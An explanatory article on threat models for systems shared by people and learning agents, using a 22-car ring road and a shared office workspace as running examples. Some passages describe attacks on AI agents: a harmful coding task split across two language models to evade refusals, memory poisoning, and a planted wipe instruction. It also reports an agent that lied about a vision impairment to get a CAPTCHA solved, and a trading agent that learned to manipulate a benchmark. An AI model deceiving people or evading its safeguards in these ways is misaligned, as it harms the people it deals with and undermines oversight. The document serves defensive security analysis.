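# Threat models for systems shared by learning agents, other machines and people

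## Fully autonomous and mixed-autonomy systems, and what a threat model contains

A mixed-autonomy system is one in which people and autonomous machines act in the same environment and affect one another. Examples include roads that carry both self-driving and ordinary cars, stock markets with human traders and trading programs, and online workspaces where employees and software agents edit the same files. A system is fully autonomous if every participant that acts in it is a machine, as on a warehouse floor closed to people. A threat model is a statement of what somebody wants to protect in such a system, from whom, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It is harder to write when the system includes people, mostly because the writer needs a description of normal behaviour to compare an attack with, and there is no specification of how people behave.

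A participant is any person or machine whose actions change the shared environment. A learning agent is a machine whose behaviour came from training, whether or not it keeps learning in use. Learning that continues in use is called online learning. A fixed-rule agent is an autonomous machine, such as the cruise control in a family car, that follows rules that engineers wrote and does not learn from experience. Every participant has a policy, which is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. A fixed-rule agent's policy is code that somebody can read, a learning agent's is usually a neural network, and a person's is a thought process that no one has a copy of to examine.

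### Where the term comes from

The term "mixed autonomy" comes from traffic research. In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) presented a software framework for training traffic controllers in simulation. They observed that most work on self-driving cars assumed either too few automated cars to affect the surrounding traffic ("isolated autonomy") or only automated cars ("full autonomy"), and they called everything in between mixed autonomy. Under their definition, the term means little unless one specifies which kind of autonomy and which system is at issue. For example, a city that automates some of its traffic lights has mixed autonomy with respect to lights, regardless of who or what drives the cars.

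Partial automation describes how much of the driving a single vehicle's computer does and how much it leaves to the person at the wheel, whereas mixed autonomy describes all the vehicles on the road. A street with both fully self-driving and fully manual cars is therefore mixed, even if none of its cars is partially automated. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead, is harder to classify. Wu and colleagues class it with automation built for the benefit of one vehicle, but allow that it "may be viewed as an early form of mixed autonomy". They see the main difference as the objective, since cruise control is designed for one driver's comfort while they are concerned with the average speed of all vehicles. For a threat model, their concession matters more than this distinction, because other drivers react to a cruise-controlled car whatever its engineers intended.

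Later traffic papers mostly keep the narrow sense. *CoMAL* (2024), for instance, applies the term to connected autonomous vehicles sharing a road with human-driven ones. Outside traffic, *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, uses "mixed-agent groups" for much the same thing, with examples ranging from health-care teams to drivers who share no goal. The human half of these systems gets surprisingly little attention. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), current reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) mainly controls one vehicle and does little to generate varied behaviour for the traffic around it.

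### A ring road with 22 cars

Wu and colleagues based their main test on an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, in which 22 people drove round a single-lane circle 230 metres long. Although there were no junctions, lane changes or traffic lights, waves of braking formed and travelled backwards through the cars until some of them stopped. Stern and colleagues later put one automated car among 21 human drivers on a circular track and cut fuel consumption by 40%.

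In the simulated version, Wu and colleagues trained a controller for one car and simulated the other 21 drivers with a formula. The controller received its own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the gap between them. Its reward combined the average speed of all 22 cars with a penalty for accelerating. A very small neural network was enough to eliminate the stop-and-go waves. Across all the road layouts they tried, automating 5–10% of the cars raised average speed by at least 40% over simulated human driving. Because the human drivers were simulated, these results are weaker evidence about real drivers than the track experiments are.

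In a mixed version of this example, 22 cars share the same 230-metre circle. People drive 20 of them, one runs factory adaptive cruise control, and one has a learned controller of the kind just described. This mix is hypothetical, as is any number given for it without a named source. With cars 5 metres long, as in the simulation, the average gap between bumpers is 230/22 − 5, or about 5.5 metres, which leaves little room for error.

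### The same system as a game

A standard way to write down a system of several actors, each with its own goals and a partial view, is the partially observable stochastic game. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on learning agents that *ACM Computing Surveys* later published, define it by seven entries:

$$(I,\ S,\ \{A_i\},\ T,\ \{\Omega_i\},\ O,\ \{R_i\})$$

Each round begins with the environment in some state $s$ from the set $S$. Each participant $i$ in $I$ receives an observation from its own set $\Omega_i$, with probabilities given by $O$, and chooses an action $a_i$ from its available set $A_i$. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ based on the current state and all participants' actions. The reward function $R_i$ scores the result for participant $i$, and the next round begins.

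| Entry | Ring with 22 machines, one owner | Ring with 20 people and two machines |
|---|---|---|
| $I$, the participants | The owner has a list | 22 cars, as long as the ring has no entrance; on an open road, anybody's guess |
| $S$, the states | Positions and speeds | The same, plus whatever about the drivers affects their driving, such as tiredness |
| $A_i$, the actions | Accelerations within limits that the software enforces | Anything a person can do with a car, including things no engineer listed |
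| $T$, the transitions | Physics, open to measurement | The same physics |
| $\Omega_i$ and $O$, the observations | Sensor specifications | Wherever the driver happens to be looking |
| $R_i$, the rewards | The owner wrote them | Unknown, and probably different for each driver |

The seven entries give the rules and the stakes but not the policies, which determine how each participant acts. Someone who owns all 22 machines knows their policies. Wu and colleagues point out that this owner therefore does not need to model the other vehicles, and that control theory can sometimes give the best achievable performance exactly. Once people join, the designer has to deal with human dynamics that are unknown or very complicated, sensors that observe only part of the system, and control over only some of the cars.

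One might try to shrink the problem by counting the people as part of the environment. Models of a single agent traditionally did this with everyone else, as *Multi-Agent Systems* recounts. Write $a_M$ for the actions of the machines and $a_H$ for those of the people. The transition function that the machines then face is

$$\tilde T(s' \mid s, a_M) = \sum_{a_H} P(a_H \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_M, a_H)$$

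$T$ is ordinary physics, but nobody knows $P(a_H \mid s)$, the probability that the people do $a_H$ in state $s$, so $\tilde T$ is unknown too. The formula also assumes that people respond only to the present state, though a driver may remember which car braked hard two laps ago. The essay adds that people follow several plans at once and do things that are redundant, wrong or arbitrary. Summing over actions in the same way causes no problem for the cruise-control car, provided somebody has its code, because the car does one definite thing in a given state and the sum has a single term.

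A machine whose program is on file is not necessarily predictable. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents that couple a language model to a general-purpose computer. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. With limits on memory, values and running time, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete even for a verifier with the agent's full description, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. These are worst-case results about specially constructed agents, and a ring-road controller with a handful of artificial neurons is far simpler. Having the program on file does let a machine's owner run it again from the same starting point as often as necessary, which nobody can do with a human driver.

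Hidden goals can also arise in systems without people. Suppose the 22 machines belong to 22 companies. Each company has its own $R_i$ and its own policy and can only guess at the others'. On an open road or a network, it may not even know how many agents its rivals are running. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), a survey since revised, covers such decentralised collections of agents with private information and possibly competing objectives. A fully autonomous system with several owners therefore already has much of the problem, although its owners could let an inspector read their code, which is not possible with a human driver.

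### Threat models, hazards and threats

A threat model sets out who is likely to attack and why, what they are capable of, which guarantees the system should keep under which circumstances, and how an attack on those guarantees might plausibly proceed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues take roughly this list from conventional computer security. Standen and colleagues classify the attacker's knowledge and aims in more detail. An attacker may know the target's inner workings (white-box), know only what can be learned by watching or querying it (black-box), or have no knowledge of it. The aim may be to disturb the target in any way, make it take a particular action, steer it into a particular state, or change someone's reward.

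A small threat model for the ring might read as follows. The thing to protect is steady traffic without collisions. The attacker is one of the 20 drivers, who wants the learned car to brake to a standstill. He has followed it for an hour and has never seen its code. He can only accelerate and brake his own car. Such a narrow statement is useful because people can test it and easily see its gaps. For example, it leaves out two drivers working together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that the usual assumption in security is that all the compromised parties collude as if one powerful adversary controlled them.

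A hazard can cause harm without anybody intending it, while a threat has somebody's intent behind it. A driver who brakes late because he is looking at his phone is a hazard, but one who does so because he has worked out that the learned car overreacts is a threat. The speed data may be identical in both cases. Standen and colleagues define an attack as intentional manipulation, which excludes the distracted driver. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also count unintentionally misbehaving agents among the possible attackers.

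Their reason is that learning agents blur the distinction. In one of their cases, from work by Shearer and colleagues, a trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. If its owner wanted profit and never thought about manipulation, the case is a hazard by the definition above. The traders on the other side would still face an agent that adapts to them much as an attacker would. It is still worth asking where the intent came from, because a goal set by a person calls for tighter control over users, while one produced by training calls for a different reward.

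Hazards and threats also call for different measurements, and Franco and Gershenson offer a neat formal version of the difference. Let $X$ be the set of inputs on which an agent makes a dangerous request within $h$ steps. One measure of safety is that

$$P_\mu(X) < \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs in normal use. This suits a hazard. It is useless against an attacker, as they say themselves, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs from $\mu$. Their alternative requires every $x$ in $X$ to be expensive to construct:

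$$K_t(x) > k, \qquad K_t(x) = \min_{m,s}\big(|m| + \lceil \log_2 s \rceil\big)$$

The minimum is taken over programs $m$ that output $x$ within $s$ steps, so $K_t$ counts both the program's length and its running time. These definitions are presented as a discussion, not a finished standard, but the contrast also applies to driving. A braking pattern that confuses the learned car would be unacceptable if a bored driver could find it in an afternoon, even if it turned up by chance only once in ten million laps (an invented figure).

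### Five ways to reach an agent

An attack vector is the route by which an attacker affects an agent. Standen and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on attacks against trained agents in use and defences against those attacks, and identified five vectors. The ring-road examples here are illustrations.

- Action perturbation: the attacker changes an action after the agent has chosen it. The controller orders gentle braking and the attacker's code makes it an emergency stop.
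- Observation perturbation: the attacker changes what the agent observes, so that a gap of six metres reads as three.
- Communication perturbation: the attacker intercepts a message between agents and alters it on the way.
- Malicious communications: the attacker sends the agent a message of his own, such as a false report of a crash ahead.
- Natural adversarial examples: the attacker takes actions that the environment allows and so brings about a situation the agent handles badly. A driver might brake in just the wrong rhythm. A whole way of acting chosen for this purpose is an adversarial policy.

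A person can use malicious communications and natural adversarial examples without breaking into anything, since both consist of valid actions. In the survey's comparison, these are also the only two vectors that the plain game can represent, because each is a participant's choice of $a_i$. To represent an observation attack, Standen and colleagues have to add a function that changes what an agent receives, with a limit $\Delta_i$ on the size of the change. For an action attack, they add a similar function on the output side. As a rough test, an attacker needs no break-in if the attack can be written as an ordinary move by one of the participants.

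This test is only rough. Malicious communications need a channel that accepts the attacker's messages, so a driver cannot use them on a ring where the cars have no radio. But observation perturbation has a version that involves no hacking. The survey describes "patch" attacks, which change a small area of what the agent sees, and one of these worked by controlling the appearance of an object in view. A driver could try this with a sticker on the rear bumper, so a threat model for a public road should probably assume that anyone can attempt it.

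Standen and colleagues call natural adversarial examples the most feasible of the five vectors, but also the most difficult and the least effective. Their claim about effectiveness is closer to an expectation than a finding, because they leave measuring the vectors' relative impact to future work. They found only two papers on malicious communications.

All five vectors concern an agent in use. The scheme excludes poisoning, which corrupts the data or experience an agent learns from, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a trained model that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Online learning blurs this division. The survey warns that an adversary can influence the data an agent collects while it is running, so a driver who brakes oddly for a month might be attacking the learned car's training without making an illegal move.

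### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that checking the cars one at a time cannot be enough to secure the ring, because security in systems of interacting agents is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They give four reasons: agents hold information that others lack, networks amplify small disturbances, a combined system can behave like an agent in its own right, and the shared state that lets agents coordinate also gives attackers a way in.

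Their clearest evidence is an experiment by Jones and colleagues with two language models, a capable one that refused harmful requests and a weaker one with its safeguards disabled. Either model alone produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time, but a person who split the job between them succeeded 43% of the time. The weaker model was "safe" only in the sense that it couldn't do the job alone, so the experiment supports a slightly narrower claim than the slogan.

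The logic behind the claim is very short. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, considers an agent with capability $u_1$, another with capability $u_2$, and a forbidden outcome $f$ that requires both. Write $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for everything reachable from a set of capabilities $A$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

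Each agent passes inspection on its own, but the two together fail. Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the checking method, concedes that the underlying observation is old. He also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-using tasks involved a step that required several conditions to hold at once. This suggests that the structure is common, not that all of those tasks were dangerous.

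*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recounts how software engineers have met the same problem for decades under names such as "feature interaction", and *AgentRFC* (2026) describes it in the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and each other. So the claim that safe parts can form an unsafe system is well supported. It means that we can't infer a system is safe from the safety of its parts, but checking the parts is still useful. Engineers can also prove some properties of a whole system from its parts, provided each part keeps to stated assumptions about the others. The highway code gives drivers similar assumptions about each other, although drivers don't always follow it.

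In the Sugiyama experiment, a harmless version of the same effect, 22 people drove round a circle with nothing in their way, and a traffic jam still formed. In the constructed example, the learned controller trained among 21 copies of a driver formula, and the cruise control presumably passed its maker's tests. Neither the training nor the tests included the learned car following the cruise-control car with 20 real people driving around them.

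## Listing the participants and what each can see, do and change

A threat model for a mixed system starts with a list of the participants. The stochastic game specifies what each participant wants, observes and can do, but not who controls it, whether it changes with experience, or whether anyone can check its identity. An attacker can exploit any of these gaps.

For each entry on the list, the analyst answers eight questions.

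1. Who controls it? A car may have an owner, a driver and a manufacturer that can replace its software overnight.
2. What does it want?
3. What does it observe?
4. What can it do, including nothing at all?
5. Whom can it message, and who can message it?
6. Does it adapt, and how quickly?
7. Can it join or leave freely?
8. Can anyone check its identity?

It helps to mark each answer as known, guessed or unknown. Under "observes", people tend to record what a participant could look up instead of what it sees. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of an approval screen that reads "Schedule follow-up emails". Behind that label, five tools run, including a query on a database of 50,000 customer records. The label belongs in the table because it is what the reviewer sees.

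The usual mistake under "can do" is to list only a participant's own powers and leave out those it can use through an agent. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, includes the "confused deputy", an agent that has more privileges than the person instructing it and that this person can trick into using them. If a clerk cannot open the payroll but can instruct an agent that can, the clerk's entry should include access to the payroll.

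### Five roles for people

Each person on the list also needs a role, because the role determines how they interact with a machine. An operator runs the system and can stop or override a machine. A user gives a machine tasks or relies on what it produces. A fellow participant acts in the same environment for their own reasons and has no authority over the machine, like the 20 drivers on the ring. A bystander takes no part in the system but could wander into it or get hurt by it. A maintainer changes the machines, for example by updating code, recalibrating a sensor or granting a permission. One person may hold several roles. The person at the wheel of the cruise-control car is its user while the system is on, and becomes a fellow participant like the other drivers as soon as they press the brake.

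How far the list should extend is a matter of judgement. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues would include anything that can affect the agents or be affected by them, so a phishing email to a developer falls within the threat model. Taken literally, that rule would cover most of the city for a system on a public road. A workable limit is to keep a participant only if a difference in what it can see, do or change would affect an attack or a defence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also ask whether operators have the time and the mandate to review what agents produce. This is worth recording under "can do", because an operator who has a stop button but no time to watch can't stop much.

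### The ring road, filled in

In this version of the ring, the learned car drives directly behind the cruise-control car. The learned car's observations and reward come from the experiment by Wu and colleagues, and the other entries are assumptions for this example.

| | Each of the 20 drivers | Cruise-control car | Learned car | Engineer who maintains the learned car | Spectator beside the track |
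|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The driver | The maker's code; the person at the wheel sets speed and gap | The company that trained it | The company, as employer | Nobody |
| Wants | Unknown; probably to get round without a crash | A set speed and a set gap | High average speed for all 22 cars, little acceleration | Good test results | To watch |
| Observes | Mostly the car ahead, sometimes a mirror or a phone | Gap and relative speed to the car ahead | The same, plus its own speed | Recorded data, afterwards | Most of the ring |
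| Can do | Accelerate, brake, stop, fail to move off | Accelerate and brake within limits | Accelerate and brake within limits | Replace the learned car's policy | Step onto the track |
| Can message | Other drivers, by horn, brake lights and gestures | The driver behind, by brake lights | The driver behind, by brake lights | The company and the organisers | Drivers, by shouting or waving |
| Adapts | Yes | Not before an update | Only with online learning | Yes | Yes |
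| Joins or leaves freely | No, the ring is closed | No | No | With the company's permission | Yes |
| Identity | On the organisers' list | On the list, though nobody outside can see whether cruise control is on | On the list | Known to the company | Unknown |

The table is more useful when the analyst matches what one participant can do with what another observes. The learned car observes only its own speed and the cruise-control car, so the 20 drivers can affect it only through that car. The driver just ahead of the cruise-control car therefore has the most influence over the learned car.

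The attacker in the small threat model for this ring had followed the learned car for an hour, so he had the best view of it but was in the worst position to disturb it. A slowdown in a single lane travels backwards, so his would have to pass through 19 other drivers and the cruise-control car before it reached the learned car. It might grow on the way, as the waves in the Sugiyama experiment did, but he would have little control over when it arrived. He would do better to watch from behind while a friend braked in front of the learned car, but the small threat model left out this kind of collusion.

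### Behaviour classes and the BAR model

An analyst can't plan separately for every motive on the list, so the next job is to sort the participants into a few classes. Distributed computing offers a scheme for this. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, designed it for services with no central administrator, such as students in a dormitory who store backups on one another's computers. Older theory divided computers into correct and faulty ones and assumed a limit on the number of faulty ones. The limit makes no sense if every member would gain by cheating a little. Theories that allow only for selfishness have the opposite weakness, since a single broken machine may be enough to upset them. The BAR model therefore has three classes:

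- Byzantine participants may depart from the agreed protocol in any way and for any reason, including malfunction and a wish to do harm.
- Altruistic participants follow the protocol exactly, even when departing from it would pay. The word has nothing to do with kindness.
- Rational participants depart from the protocol if and only if doing so raises their net benefit, according to a utility function that the designer knows.

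The analyst classes a participant as altruistic if it would follow the rules even when doing so leaves it worse off. A participant that would not is rational if the designer knows what it gains and loses well enough to predict when it will deviate. Any other participant is Byzantine. The cruise-control car runs its program even when that leaves it worse off, so it is altruistic, at least if running that program is all the protocol requires. The same is true of the learned car while its learning is off. With online learning, its behaviour shifts towards whatever raises its reward, so "rational" fits better.

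The drivers are the difficulty. Nobody knows their utility functions, and the definition puts participants with unknown ones among the Byzantine. On a strict reading the ring then has 20 Byzantine participants, while Aiyer and colleagues assume that their number $f$ among $n$ participants satisfies

$$f \le \frac{n-2}{3}$$

For $n = 22$ the limit allows six. It applies to computers that have to agree by exchanging messages. It doesn't carry over to a single-lane road, where one parked car stops everybody, though the three classes are still useful there. In practice the analyst assumes a rough utility function for the drivers, such as getting round soon without a crash or much effort, and calls them rational, so the classification is only as good as that assumption.

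The model also fits people poorly because it gives each participant one permanent class. Within half an hour, a driver may leave a generous gap in the first few laps (altruistic), look at his phone in the tenth (Byzantine), and close up on the car ahead in the twentieth because he wants to go home (rational). The simplest fix is to assign a class to each participant in each situation, so that the driver's entry reads "rational when late, Byzantine when distracted".

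Even then, the model puts carelessness in the same class as sabotage. It makes the usual security assumption of a single coordinating adversary, but distracted drivers don't coordinate. A defence that could withstand six drivers conspiring is therefore stronger than needed when all six are merely distracted, although a loud bang beside the track might distract them all at once. How often people make mistakes is a separate estimate.

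Some assumptions about rational participants also suit computers better than people. Aiyer and colleagues assume that a participant doesn't care who asks for its help, and suggest hiding the requester's identity if it does. But a driver can often see that the car ahead is a robot, and so may treat it differently.

The 2005 design also depends on a trusted authority that controls who may join and gives each member one identity that others can check. The authority makes it possible to punish the owners of misbehaving machines with fines or disgrace. Punishment is easiest when the misbehaviour leaves proof. A computer that signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data has in effect supplied proof against itself, but if it fails to reply, there may be only two conflicting accounts of what happened. Most bad driving leaves no such proof, since a driver who brakes for no reason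 can claim that he saw something.

### What existing procedures ask about people

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the threat catalogue in *Agentic AI* to systems of several software agents. The catalogue comes with six yes-or-no questions about the system. The fifth is whether the AI needs human engagement to achieve its goals or function effectively. If it does, two threats apply. Attackers may overwhelm human reviewers with requests, or they may use an agent to mislead someone who trusts it. For example, a hijacked assistant may replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, so that an employee pays the attacker. The sixth question is about interacting agents, and the threats under it include attacks by people.

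Nothing in this sequence of questions prompts the analyst to list people who only work alongside the agent. The learned car needs no one's approval to brake, so the answer to the fifth question is no, and the analysis leaves out 20 drivers. The car is a slightly unfair example because OWASP's catalogue covers agents built on language models, but the answer is also no for an office agent that edits shared files without approval.

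The companion framework, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the "agent ecosystem" in which agents meet applications and users. Huang (2025) proposed it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* because older methods did little to address learning or interaction between agents. A ten-phase playbook, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, builds on his layers and on OWASP's guide. It comes closer to a participant table because its second phase inventories every component. Human users share the seventh layer with outside programs and other agents. The third phase lists five kinds of attacker: external attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, nation states and automated threats. Employees with legitimate access are included only if they act maliciously, so the list omits careless employees, who are probably more common.

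In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 further classes of threat and judge that OWASP's guide does not cover ten of them at all. The roles they define (planner, executor, verifier and refiner) are all for agents. Only one of the 17 classes directly concerns attacks on people: the use of AI-written messages to manipulate or blackmail the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The classes include innocent failures by machines, such as a task that changes a little each time one agent hands it to another, but not the equivalent failure by a person, such as a manager who gives vague instructions.

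Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats and ranked OWASP's first, with 65.3% coverage. The ranking is weak evidence because they used generative AI to draft the threats. They also report in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% coverage.

For road vehicles, the 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 includes a procedure for threat analysis and risk assessment. The analyst lists the assets in a vehicle system, such as the messages to its brakes, and works out the damage if an asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The analyst then traces how an attacker could cause the loss and rates the attack's impact and feasibility. People appear as road users who suffer the damage and as attackers with some level of skill and equipment. The procedure has no obvious place for an attack in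 which a driver brakes in a rhythm that confuses a learned controller. Every sensor reading is correct and every message is authentic, so no asset has lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, starts from losses instead of attackers. The analyst names the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls what. The analyst then looks for cases where it would be unsafe for a controller to omit a control action, take it wrongly, time it badly or continue it for too long, and asks how each case could come about. The diagram includes both people and machines, each with a view of the situation that may be wrong. The analysis can therefore easily include a driver who means no harm but thinks the cruise control is still on after it has switched itself off.

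STPA handles participants of equal standing less well. Its diagram shows lines of control, so the analyst has to enter 20 drivers who control only themselves as disturbances or add links for them. Its basic steps also don't include checking whether participants can join freely or prove who they are. STPA is still probably the best starting point for covering participants who mean no harm, and the analyst can then add malicious ones from the attacker lists.

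### An online workspace

The same questions work for a workspace that staff share with language-model agents. The entries are again assumptions, and the table is shorter.

| | Observes | Can do | Adapts | Joining and identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Files they open, agents' summaries | Edit files, instruct agents | Yes | Staff login |
| The company's agent | Files, messages and web pages | Edit files, send email, run tools | Through stored memory | An access key, which may outlast the task |
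| A supplier's agent | Shared folders | Edit shared files, post messages | Unknown | The supplier vouches for it |
| Administrator | Logs and settings | Change permissions, models and instructions | Yes | Staff login |
| Outsider who sends email | Replies | Put text where an agent will read it | Yes | Often none |

Joining is much easier here than on a closed ring, and one person may control several identities. Attackers can also exploit an agent's ability to learn. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent stores in its memory that chartered flights are free. People's absences matter too. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker who submits a request on a Friday to a system that approves anything unanswered after two hours. The reviewer is on the list of participants but won't be back until Monday, so the system approves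 the request without review.

### Participants that lists leave out

Bystanders are easy to forget because they have no task in the system. If a spectator steps onto the ring and a driver brakes hard to avoid him, the speed data will include the braking but not the reason for it. Anyone who later searches the data for attacks could wrongly suspect the driver. Online, an agent can also recruit a bystander as a participant. OWASP cites an agent that hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment.

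When the list leaves out maintainers, their influence tends to appear as a change in behaviour that nothing in the environment explains. OWASP describes a case in which an attacker planted an instruction to wipe the user's system in the public code of Amazon's Q coding agent, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update. The instruction failed to run as intended, but the update affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it. A threat model that listed only the developers and their agents would have left out whoever could change the code.

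Lists of participants often record other firms' machines as people. If three of the 20 drivers on the ring switch on their own cruise control without telling the organisers, the organisers will record the cars' steady following as human driving, and any model of human driving fitted to those data will be wrong. They may not notice the mistake until a manufacturer updates its software and all three cars start driving differently on the same morning. In the workspace, if a supplier's agent works through an employee's login, its edits will appear in the record as the employee's, even if they continue at an even pace all night.

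## Predicting people who mean no harm

The participant table for the ring road lists what the 20 drivers want as "unknown". That is too vague for an analyst who wants to test the learned car before it drives among people, or to decide afterwards whether one of them was attacking it. The analyst needs a human model, a formula or program that stands in for people when engineers design or test a system. It estimates $P(a_H \mid s)$, the probability that the people do $a_H$ in state $s$. Engineers can write a rule for how people behave, assume that people choose sensibly with some noise, or imitate recorded behavior. Instead of predicting people, they can also work out the worst that people could do.

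### Hand-written rules

Many traffic simulations use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing presented in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* and tested on jams on German motorways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

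Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ how much faster the driver is going than that car. The driver prefers a speed of $v_0$ on an empty road, stops a distance $s_0$ behind a stationary car, and otherwise keeps a gap of $T$ seconds of travel. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate, and $\delta$ controls how the acceleration fades as the driver approaches $v_0$. The gap the driver wants at this moment is $s^*$. If the actual gap is much smaller, the last term in the bracket dominates and the driver brakes.

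For the ring, take the values that Poudel, Li and Li (2024) used in *CARL*, a study of more realistic simulated drivers: $a=1$, $b=1.5$, $T=1$, $\delta=4$ and $s_0=2$, in metres and seconds. The desired speed hardly matters in a jam, so 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) will do. Suppose a driver is doing 4 m/s, 5.5 metres behind a car doing 3 m/s. Then

$$s^* = 2+4+\frac{4\times 1}{2\sqrt{1.5}}\approx 7.63,\qquad \dot v\approx 1-0.0002-\left(\frac{7.63}{5.5}\right)^2\approx -0.93$$

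So the driver brakes gently, at 0.93 m/s². If the car ahead were also doing 4 m/s, the driver would brake at only 0.19 m/s². At 3.5 m/s the desired gap is exactly 5.5 metres, so all 22 cars could circulate steadily at that speed if every driver followed the formula.

The IDM has few parameters, most of them measurable, and anyone can check its output with a calculator. It also models traffic as a whole well. Treiber and colleagues simulated identical cars and qualitatively reproduced several kinds of motorway congestion by varying only $T$.

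The IDM does less well on individual drivers. Poudel and colleagues took 172,000 accelerations from recordings of car-following on a US motorway and found values up to 3 m/s² in both directions. Their simulated IDM drivers, even with random noise added, mostly stayed within 0.5 m/s². Treiber and colleagues list being free of accidents among the formula's advantages, but this suits the study of jams better than the study of safety. Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless used it for every human driver in a simulated network of 14 junctions, and reported that as few as 0.12% of vehicles collided in some set-ups. Such figures may be informative about conflicts at junctions, but they can't include drivers who hit the car ahead because they were looking at a phone.

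### Noisy rational choice

A car-following rule is no help in predicting whether a driver will let somebody merge. A more general approach is to describe what people want and assume that they usually, but not always, pick the better option. The standard formula is Boltzmann choice:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

$U(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

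Suppose a gap opens in front of a driver on the ring, who values closing it at 2 and hanging back at 1 (invented numbers). With $\beta=1$, the driver closes it with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. With $\beta=3$, the probability is 95%. Because the model gives a probability for each option, an analyst can calculate how surprising a move was, which a single predicted acceleration does not allow. Transport researchers call this formula the logit model. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, mention it as an example of how human route choice varies, but argue that no accurate model of route choice exists yet.

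The formula's predictions depend on how the analyst lists the options. If "close the gap" is split into "close it briskly" and "close it gently", both worth 2, the chance that the driver hangs back falls from 27% to 16%, although nothing about the driver has changed. The formula also makes serious mistakes far too rare. If the analyst adds a third option to the original pair, hitting the car ahead, and values it at −20, then with $\beta=1$ the driver takes it about once in five billion choices. Real drivers hit the car ahead far more often than that without choosing to, because they fail to see it.

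The analyst also has to guess $U$. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a cooking game in which a person prefers to make tomato soup and acts perfectly rationally on that preference. The agent they are playing with ignores the preference and adds onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing to either of them.

### Imitation of recorded behaviour

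If nobody can write down what people want, a program can still copy what they did. In behaviour cloning, the simplest version, engineers collect $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and a person's action $a_i$, then adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ to reduce its average error. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* gives the quantity to minimise as

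$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),a_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance between the policy's action and the person's. Poudel and colleagues trained a network of only 801 parameters this way to turn a driver's speed, gap and leader's speed into an acceleration.

Imitation picks up habits that no engineer would think to write down. It is unreliable in situations missing from the recordings, and a clone's own small errors can lead it into them. Poudel and colleagues use their clone only at close range and draw accelerations at random from the data at longer gaps. The shortage is worse for a new kind of machine, because recordings made before anyone encountered the learned car contain no reactions to it. Recordings meant to show human driving can also include cars on cruise control.

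Any of these predictors may look accurate one step ahead and be poor ten steps ahead. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025) analyse this in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, with one automated car planning around one short-sighted and imperfect human driver. Suppose each single-step prediction has an average error $\mu$ and a random spread $\sigma$. In one dimension, the error term in their bound on the car's loss, for a prediction $l$ steps ahead, is

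$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{l(l+1)}{2}\right)^2\mu^2+\tfrac{l(l+1)}{2}\,\sigma^2}$$

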